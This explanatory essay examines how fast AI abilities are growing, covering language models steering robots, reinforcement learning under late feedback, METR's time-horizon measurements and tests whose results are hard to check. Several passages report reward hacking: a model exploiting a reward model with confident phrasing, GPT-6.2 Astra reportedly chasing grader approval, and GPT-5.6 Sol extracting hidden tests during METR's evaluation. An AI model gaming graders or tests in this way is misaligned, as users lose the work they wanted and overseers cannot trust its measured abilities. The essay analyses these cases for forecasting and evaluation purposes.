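Nearly all of these robots spend most of their time standing still. The usual step limit on RoboDojo allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing, more than forty times the longest of these. A real humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, and one attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

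A simulator pauses while the model computes, so the delay doesn't lower the score. Real hardware doesn't pause, and it also wears. On one robot, the finger joints stalled under load and heated up to 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. On another, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. Attempts to insert a plug sometimes ended when the arm's built-in protection tripped, and the model cannot recover from that kind of fault.

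To test the effect of delays, the team built a simulated flat whose clock keeps running while the model decides and the robot acts. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly concluded that it should turn the burner off once the egg had set. Reaching that decision took 8 seconds, and the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. In another run, the robot opened the refrigerator to put milk away and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit.

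Walking leaves even less room for error. An attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, lasted 5 seconds because the model couldn't keep up. The humanoids in these tests stay on their feet because an existing controller handles the legs and balance, while the language model chooses where they go.

The cost varies a lot with the task. Toropov's trials cost about $5 each. The SenseTime-led team estimates a price of about a dollar per million tokens, which puts an episode of LIBERO-Long++, a nearly solved benchmark, at about a dollar. Each episode took nearly an hour. Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in a RoboDojo test, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per finished task.

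Most of that $115 per finished task goes to failed attempts. Each attempt costs about $11.50 and lasts about 3 minutes, and the model finishes about one in ten. If it finished nine in ten, the cost per finished task would fall to about $13. Playground projects a success rate close to nine in ten within a year if the pace of progress since September holds, and about one in four if progress returns to its two-year average. The faster pace depends heavily on two releases in November, eight days apart.

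One way to make the model compute less while the robot is moving is to have it write the control program beforehand. In a test called Robots' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, and debugged them in simulation. The testers then froze the programs, which called the model only at fixed points, to locate objects in the camera image. On a real two-armed robot, the programs succeeded 85.6% of the time, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

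A language model can also hand the movements to a fast specialised model. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which Astra chooses the next subgoal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small third model checks whether it is finished. On tasks that require memory, this system succeeded 79% of the time, with an average of 3.6 calls to Astra and 81 seconds per episode. However, the language model also has to supervise the specialised one. On RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time alone and 5.8% when Astra only set its goals. Success rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed and corrected each batch of four proposed movements, and to 54.2% when it also had its notes from the demonstrations, at about seven times the token cost.

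A general model can control a robot without robot recordings if slow operation is acceptable, but handing the movements to a specialised model such as π0.5 makes recordings necessary again. Some researchers want to avoid the specialised model altogether. In HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, Astra directs a humanoid through a library of reusable movement skills, and the robot has cleared up a kitchen this way. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) reports that the team's videos are heavily sped up.

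### From single actions to a whole job

Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, takes its tasks from real jobs, such as making milk tea and coffee or scanning goods at a till. The first round covered 16 complete workflows in 8 simulated workplaces. The model gets roughly the information a new employee would get, without step-by-step instructions, and has one attempt at each workflow. A reference program with access to the simulator's internal state completed every workflow first, so all of them can be done.

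Nine leading models each controlled a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and all nine completed none of the 16 workflows. In a second test without the robot's body, the models steered two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 then completed 5 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. On those five workflows, then, Fable 5.2 could plan the right steps in the right order, and it failed with the full robot because of the physical limits of the arms and base. Even without the body, it averaged about 5 hours and 54 million input tokens per workflow.

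Fable used 38% of its tool calls to write code and handle files, for instance to process camera images so it could see details better. Astra and two other models made no such calls. Between 83% and 87% of their calls were movement commands, and the rest were sensor checks.

The models did far better on pieces of a job. The makers cut the work into 80 subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state, and Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of them. That is an average of five subtasks per workflow. If each succeeded independently at that rate, a model would get through all five

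0.4875⁵ ≈ 2.8%

of the time, or less than once in 16 workflows. Opus completed two, a little better than this crude estimate, probably because some workflows are much easier than others. In a real sequence each step also starts from whatever the last one left behind. Loosely packed coffee grounds spoil the extraction later, even if every following movement is perfect. Someone who saw only the 48.75% would badly overestimate how close the model is to holding down a job in a café.

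### OpenAI moves its roboticists

OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later attributed this partly to a shortage of robot data and partly to a belief that other methods would reach general AI more efficiently. The company rebuilt the team in 2024 and dissolved it again in November 2026, for nearly the opposite reason. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers moved to the main research organisation, and the hardware and applied groups to the part of the company that builds products.

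A spokesperson told Shao that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had expected to base their robotics work on models like Sora. Sora generates video, so it has to capture something of how objects move. OpenAI then found that its general models, including Astra, could be used directly on robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

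This is evidence of what OpenAI believes, and the company knows more about its models than outsiders do. But it had other reasons to reorganise. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, is preparing for a possible stock market listing, and had already dropped Sora to save computing power. It still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027, so it has not concluded that a robot needs only a good language model.

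### What carried over to robots

The language models that moved robot arms in these tests learned from more than text. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, and Astra takes images as input. Astra is also very good at operating a computer, which is much like controlling a robot, since in both cases the model looks at an image, moves something to a position and looks again. Training on screens may well have taught it something about steering a gripper by camera. None of these tests separates the contribution of text from that of images and practice, so they are not evidence that text alone would have been enough.

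There is decent evidence that skills learned elsewhere carried over to robot control. Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between robot control and coding benchmark scores across 21 language models in its index. A smaller observation from the SenseTime-led team is more convincing. When asked to put a flower into a vase, Astra couldn't see the vase's mouth with the camera on the arm holding the stem, so it moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera had a view, then inserted the flower. Astra is unlikely to have learned this by copying people who steer robots by remote control, because they watch the scene with their own eyes and rarely move a camera to get a better view.

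Playground believes that the laboratories have been training their newest models specifically for robots. Models released before October had about as much robot skill as their coding scores would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above that trend, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival nine times higher than the trend would predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points above it. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by only 7 while the robot rating rose by 317. Google's Gemini 4 gained 20 percentiles in coding between two versions, and its robot rating rose by 70. Playground admits that public results can't establish the cause.

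If the suspicion is right, part of the doubling on Ember-0 came from robot training, and the September and October results are better evidence of transfer than the more impressive November ones. In the earlier results, a model whose robot skill was in line with its programming skill picked up and placed 17 of 18 rigid objects correctly.

华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test, RoboColiseum, in which the model recognised a pan but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When someone added a written hint to hold the pan by its handles, the model carried it with both hands. Any cookery book implies that pans are held by their handles, so the model almost certainly had this fact but didn't use it at the right moment. Such failures should become rarer as models get better at using what they have learned. A hint would not have helped with the plug,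 because that task depends on forces that the cameras don't record.

In the same test, all four general models beat the specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but trailed the best specialised model at handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually do both kinds of work. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because such a model reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on board a robot, which may lose its internet connection.

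For forecasting, physical tasks now divide by how much delay they tolerate. Sorting rigid objects on a table tolerates delay, and success at it has recently risen as general models have improved. Forecasters can reasonably use the trend in those models to predict further progress, and estimate the robot's cost and speed separately. Catching objects, walking over rough ground and pushing a plug past the rim of its socket still depend on a fast controller that somebody has to build or train, and a language model's test scores are a poor guide to when that will happen.

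## Long tasks with rare or late feedback

Many desk tasks give a model little information about how well it did, and give it late. Designing a clinical trial, choosing a research topic and planning a large software system all have this problem, although they need no physical work and people write about them at length. Similarly, when somebody opens a café on the wrong street, the accounts may take two years to show it, and they won't show whether the street, the menu or the prices caused the losses. When a robot drops a cup, by contrast, its cameras show the result within a second.

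### How much one result can teach

Text prediction corrects the model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on a long task often gives a single result at the end, when the finished program passes its tests or fails them. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in that result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from one pass-or-fail attempt is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability of success p is 0.5. At 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, because an expected success adds little. Making a fairly reliable model very reliable therefore takes many attempts, even at short tasks.

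In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. In pretraining, a token of text provides at most about 16 bits, enough to pick it out from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Late in training, when the model can already guess much of the text, a new token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1 model used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so a pass or fail result provided less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that a run produces about a million tokens. Pretraining would provide about 3 million bits from the same number of tokens.

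These figures are upper limits, and Ord gives several reasons to treat them with care. A model may not absorb everything it receives, and a grader can award partial marks instead of only a pass or fail. The bits also differ in value. Whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and the web has many such comments. The handicap grows as models improve, because developers move on to longer tasks and the bits per token fall again. This answers the objection that a constant handicap, however large, would shift the curve of ability against computing power sideways without making it flatter.

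Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is that it builds a narrower range of skills than pretraining. Models learned about Ming dynasty politics and fan fiction from web text without anyone planning it, whereas reinforcement learning improves the skills developers choose to train. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at single games, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Ord therefore expected fewer surprising new abilities from later models. The robot results of autumn 2026 are some evidence against this, since GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, could steer robot arms it had probably never trained on. Outsiders can't tell how much of this ability came from pretraining.

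Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how inefficient reinforcement learning is. By its estimate, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model compute 100 times as much when it answers. Developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. It adds that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of computing at answer time.

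### Finding the step that mattered

Even a full bit doesn't identify which of a million tokens to change. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, deals with it by brute force. After each run, the training program moves the model's parameters in the direction

g = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the score of the run, and b is a baseline, such as the average score. The action at step t is aₜ, and sₜ is everything the model had seen by then. Each term in the sum is the change in parameters that would make one action more likely. The update makes every action in a run more likely if the run scored above b and less likely if it scored below, whether or not the action itself was good. The method still works over many runs, because good actions appear more often in high-scoring runs.

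The longer the task, the more runs this takes. Suppose an agent runs a café for a year and makes T separate choices. For each one it flips a coin between a good option, which adds 1 to the year's profit, and a bad one, which subtracts 1. It sees only the total. The signal about any one choice has size 1, and the noise from all the other choices has a standard deviation of √(T − 1). Averaging over n runs divides the noise by √n, so the signal is twice as large as the noise when

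n = 4 × (T − 1)

| Choices per run | Runs needed | Choices made in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 360 |
| 100 | 396 | 39,600 |
| 1,000 | 3,996 | about 4 million |

A task with 100 times as many choices needs about 11,000 times as much practice. If the agent saw the effect of each choice straight away, a single run would be enough.

A pass-or-fail score can be much worse feedback than a total score. If a run passes only when every choice is right, an agent that flips coins will pass a task of 20 choices about once in a million runs. Until its first pass, every run gets the same score and the agent learns nothing. Pretraining gets models past this point. A model that already makes 99% of its choices correctly passes the 20-choice task 82% of the time, so it has both successes and failures to learn from. At the same accuracy, it passes a task of 1,000 choices only about once in 23,000 runs.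 Reinforcement learning is therefore good at extending what a model can sometimes do, but very slow at tasks where the model almost never succeeds.

One remedy is a value function, a second predictor that estimates the final result from each point along the way. If the café's expected profit drops just after the agent signs a lease, training can penalize that decision the same day. A good value function provides many early signals instead of one late one, but it also has to learn from final results, so training it requires data from enough cafés whose results are known.

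David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue for learning this way in their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say human data can't take AI much further in fields such as mathematics and science, because it doesn't contain what people haven't yet discovered. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through practice. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. Measurable consequences, such as changes in a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, would serve as rewards, and value functions would let agents learn before an outcome is complete.

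AlphaProof is a strong example of a system learning through practice beyond what humans have written down, but a proof checker can check its work exactly and almost immediately. The health assistant is a better example of late feedback, and a harder case, because resting heart rate changes slowly and responds to illness, stress and the weather as well as to advice.

### The clock

If a model learns to run a café from each year's results, more computing power can't make those results arrive sooner. Having the model manage a thousand cafés would reduce the noise in each round of learning, but each round would still take a year. The model would get five rounds in five years, while a chess program can get through more than that in a few minutes.

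The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives a milder example. If a video game takes ten hours to finish, a billion attempts take ten billion hours, or about 14 months spread over a million machines. A developer can shorten this by running the game faster, since it exists only in a computer, but nobody can speed up a child's growth or a ten-year lease.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimating when transformative AI will arrive combined these obstacles into one measure, effective horizon length. The AI Futures Project quotes her definition, which is how much data, on average, the model must process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of certainty, whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", which count a model's experience at roughly a human pace. Rare results, slow consequences, chance, misleading early signals, and uncommon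 but very important situations all lengthen the horizon. In the coin-flipping example, the effective horizon is one choice when the agent sees each effect immediately and about 4 million when it sees only the total after 1,000 choices.

Cotra proposed that the longer a task's effective horizon, the more computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If so, models should master work with quick feedback first, and long projects should need far more training. To test this, researchers need to measure how long a task models can handle, using the same method across many generations of models.

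### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed such a measure at METR. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a particular kind of file takes three seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading simulation takes eight hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length t of each task. Then they ran each model on each task about eight times and fitted this curve:

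p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitted number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

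In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that once models can do a task half the time, it takes about two more doublings of the horizon before they can do it 80% of the time, which meant 14 months at the pace of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, though people often read it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used to measure difficulty are those of outsiders who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.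 Models do worse on messier tasks, and METR found a large drop in performance when people judged the work as a whole.

The horizon doesn't measure feedback delay either. An eight-hour programming task has one final score, but the model can run its code every few minutes and read the errors. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models struggled more in environments without clear feedback loops, or where they had to look for information. A task of the same length in human hours can therefore be much harder if the model can't check its progress along the way.

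Models seem to fail at long tasks mostly because the tasks contain something the model can't do, and a longer task is more likely to contain such a thing. If models instead had a fixed chance of making a mistake in every minute of work, repeated attempts at the same task should have different results, but mostly they don't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

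### How fast horizons are growing

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. METR has since enlarged its collection of tasks twice, and its estimates of the pace have changed:

| Models and tasks | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| Since 2019, with the January 2026 tasks for newer models | 196 days |
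| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days |

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure horizons like that. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but said it had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

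The 20 November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgment than on code.

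A model with a 16-hour horizon needs about 3.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. That takes about two years at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, and about one year at the newer pace of one every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months equals a tenfold increase per year. An earlier analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found the same pace in METR's previous data, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Like Ord, it argued that developers can multiply a small budget quickly but not a large one. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November.

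### How much to trust the numbers

The re-analyses of autumn 2026 left the estimated growth rate largely unchanged but cast doubt on the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual programmers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks, and the growth rate could be wrong.

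METR had already found similar sensitivity in its own data. In a March 2026 analysis, it treated Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten out to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original collection had very few tasks of 2 to 4 hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its score by training on such contests.

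In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) asked whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, without assuming its shape. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

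Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the results matched METR's curve almost perfectly. But they see no reason why the relationship between ability and human time should stay straight beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take up to 30 hours. It could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply without much gain in ability, or it could steepen. Most work with very late feedback takes far longer than 30 hours, so the lack of data on longer tasks is the biggest gap in the evidence.

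*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the harshest critique, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well their models handle their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September, the trend implied nearly 27 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

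Some of that gap probably comes from how task length is measured. If the companies rate a task by how long an experienced employee would take, METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers would account for a factor of 5 to 18. Naam also converted scores from another index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements directly, and discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Still, these differences may not account for a factor of 33, and they don't explain the slower growth. The trend is good evidence about speed on self-contained, well-specified tasks, but it probably greatly overestimates the length of real jobs a model can take over.

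### Testing Cotra's prediction

The broad pattern fits Cotra's idea. Models became good at programming and competition mathematics, where a checker responds in seconds, before they became good at choosing research directions. The record doesn't fit a stricter version, in which a model has to train at the horizon at which it will work. GPT-2 got feedback on every token throughout its training, and GPT-4 did for nearly all of its training, yet the horizon grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4. Learning to predict text taught models to do tasks hundreds or thousands of tokens long, because those tasks use the same knowledge as the text.

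Outcome-based training then extended models' time horizons from minutes to hours, which also suggests that models can gain some ability at year-long tasks without practising them. The effective horizon is a good guide to how much training it takes to learn a skill from scratch, but a poor one for tasks that mostly recombine skills the model already has.

### Cutting a long job into short ones

A person who can plan, keep notes, learn and recover from setbacks can handle a project of almost any length. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook in stages, first programming the site, then raising money, then hiring. Going from tasks of a second to tasks of a day takes many new skills, but going from a year to a thousand years may take hardly any. If models acquire these general skills, their horizons, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, could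 therefore grow faster than exponentially and eventually stop being informative.

METR's time-horizon measure already becomes unreliable near the top of the human range. By the same formula, the people in the 2025 study had a time horizon of only about an hour, mostly because they gave up on hard tasks that paid little.

Software provides the best evidence for the argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR estimates would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. AI agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, both with flaws. These projects would take a person weeks or months, so the agents did better than a simple reading of their time horizons would have suggested. As with the programs that models rebuilt in MirrorCode, an exact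 specification let the agents check each piece as they went.

Whether this works elsewhere depends on how well an early check predicts the late result. Suppose a model drafts 100 plans and picks the one that does best on an early check. If the check and the true outcome both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chosen plan's true outcome will on average be about 2.5 × r standard deviations better than a typical plan's. That is 2.5 for a perfect check and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.3. Drafting more plans helps very little, because even with a perfect check the best of 10,000 plans is only about 3.9 standard deviations above average.

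In a well-known medical case, the early check was misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death and show up on a monitor within days. In a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. Doctors could only find this out by waiting and counting deaths. A better model might have predicted the danger sooner from the pharmacology, but it would have had no short practice task that gave the right answer.

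Running a shop lies somewhere in between. Andon Labs built a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and handles refunds, and its score is the bank balance at the end. A run takes thousands of messages and tens of millions of tokens. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 a few months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Newer models have very likely earned more.

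The models in this test got feedback from sales every day, but those sales didn't show that another supplier would have charged half as much. A model that overpays can still see its balance rise, and nothing in the simulation corrects it unless it compares prices on its own. In much of business, results show how a decision turned out but not how the alternatives would have, and dividing the year into days doesn't provide that missing information.

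Long jobs also give people time to learn. In METR's 2025 data, people generally did better on a hard task when they spent more time on it, while the models' scores levelled off. Models have since become better at using what they learn during a task, mostly by taking notes. GPT-6 Astra's notes helped it with simulated robot tasks, but the tasks were short and the notes came from demonstrations supplied to it. In a year-long job, the model has to work out for itself which of several thousand events it should learn from and which were due to luck.

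A model could learn most of the café business from quick feedback. It can practise costing a menu, planning shifts and bargaining with coffee suppliers, and it can study the accounts of thousands of other cafés to estimate what a location is worth. It would still be uncertain how the neighbourhood will change over a ten-year lease. Better general knowledge improves that forecast, but each forecast still takes ten years to score.

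## Work whose quality cannot be checked quickly

Some work is hard to check because its results take time to appear, and some because people disagree about what is good. If a café owner signs a bad lease, the losses will eventually show up in the accounts, and everyone who reads them will agree that the café lost money. If the owner asks two friends to choose between two drafts of a page about the building's history for the back of the menu, they can read both in five minutes. But one may prefer the plain draft and the other the funny one, and more time won't settle which of them is right.

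People often call both problems "slow feedback", but delay and disagreement are separate, and a task can have either one without the other.

| Work | When the evidence comes in | Do competent judges agree on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a form that a program can check | Within minutes | Yes |
| Finding out whether a drug prolongs life | After years | Yes, if the trial is large enough |
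| Editing an essay for style | Immediately | Often not |
| Choosing a research direction | After years | Often not |

The choice of a research direction is hard to judge because the work may take ten years to produce results, and even then critics can argue that another direction would have produced better ones.

Editors and researchers work almost entirely in writing. They produce marked-up drafts, referee reports, grant applications and long email arguments, all of which a model can read and write. Their work can be represented in tokens as easily as programming can, and there is a large record of it. But that record mostly lacks a reliable sign of which edits and arguments were good, so a model may not be able to learn a task from text even when the task can be fully expressed as text.

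### Training without a reliable check

Suppose that one referee report in five names the real flaw in a paper, and that the other four complain about something harmless. A model gives probability p to naming the real flaw. If we treat that choice as a single token, the model's average penalty in bits is

−0.2 × log₂ p − 0.8 × log₂(1 − p)

Text prediction trains a model to find flaws as often as the referees in the record did, and it penalizes the model for doing better. Suppose the referees named a paper's real flaw 20% of the time. The model's expected penalty for predicting whether a report names the flaw is lowest, at about 0.72 bits, when it gives that outcome a probability of 0.2. A model that named the flaw 90% of the time would be a much better referee, but its expected penalty would be about 2.7 bits.

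The model can do better if the text contains clues about quality. For example, if referees at one careful journal identify a paper's real flaw half the time, a model that has learned this can imitate their reports when asked. The text also includes some later corrections, such as retractions and failed replications. But a journal's reputation is a rough guide, and most bad reports are never corrected.

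Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the record, but it needs a score for every attempt. Where no program can supply one, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number r, and the training fits these numbers so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

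If people prefer A three times out of four, A's number ends up about 1.1 higher than B's. If they split evenly, the two numbers are equal, so training favors neither.

A learned score also has mistakes that a model can exploit. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each real improvement to an argument and, because its human raters favored confident writing, a tenth of a point for each confident phrase. If the model being trained finds a real improvement once in 50 tries but can add a confident phrase every time, then 50 tries earn 1 point for better arguments and 5 points for confident phrasing. Having the raters score the arguments directly wouldn't help, because they also favor confident writing.

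Something like this may be happening in current products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what one would expect from training against imperfect graders.

### Wei's rule

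In 2025 Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, generalized this dependence on scores in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writing that the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei reasons that anyone who can verify solutions can also set up reinforcement learning, using the verdict as the score. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

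Wei calls a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Preparation can make a task more verifiable. For example, the programming site LeetCode supplies tests with each exercise, so nobody has to read the code to see whether it works. Sometimes preparation removes only part of the checking. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a checker can use a list of famous ones but still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

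The rule explains a lot, but "proportional" is too strong. A computer can check the factors of a 617-digit number in a tiny fraction of a second, yet nobody knows a practical way to find them for the numbers that protect online banking. This objection doesn't apply to Wei's prediction, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But the prediction sets no date, so a checkable task that AI can't yet do doesn't disprove it. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug, a task that is easy to check, and the prediction could still be true.

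Wei's rule also fails in the other direction. Models learned early to hold a good conversation, reply tactfully to a child and translate fluently, although nobody has a quick, objective test for any of these. They learned from an enormous record of people doing these things reasonably well, and matching the typical performance in that record is enough for these jobs. The rule describes reinforcement learning much better than it describes pretraining, and it matters most for work in which the record is poor or people want something better than the record contains.

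Scoring work with a program also does not always check its quality. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. For instance, the model extracted a task's hidden tests.

### Mathematics as the checkable case

Mathematics has the best check. A mathematician or a model can write a proof as a series of formal steps in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so confident phrasing doesn't help a wrong proof pass. A model can make millions of attempts, and the program applies the same rules to each one.

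In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the proof is in Lean. The world's best mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture, so there was no successful proof on record, but this did not prevent Claude from finding one.

Physics calculations can almost be checked quickly, because an expert can at least compare final answers. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write scripts, got 98% of them right for under $3 each on average. The physicists first marked several of its correct answers wrong, but the model had found errors in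 the physicists' own solutions.

When a model and an expert get different answers to a calculation, checking the work line by line can show which is wrong. No comparable procedure can settle whether an essay's opening paragraph is dull, and training against the expert's opinion counts the model as wrong whenever the two differ.

Even in mathematics, the check covers only part of the work. Lean confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether it was worth proving and whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had settled both questions long ago. Physicists likewise chose 50 problems for *TheoPhysEval* that they knew had definite answers, and the 98% does not measure that part of research.

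### Judging research proposals

Several groups have tested that missing part directly, by asking models which research ideas are good.

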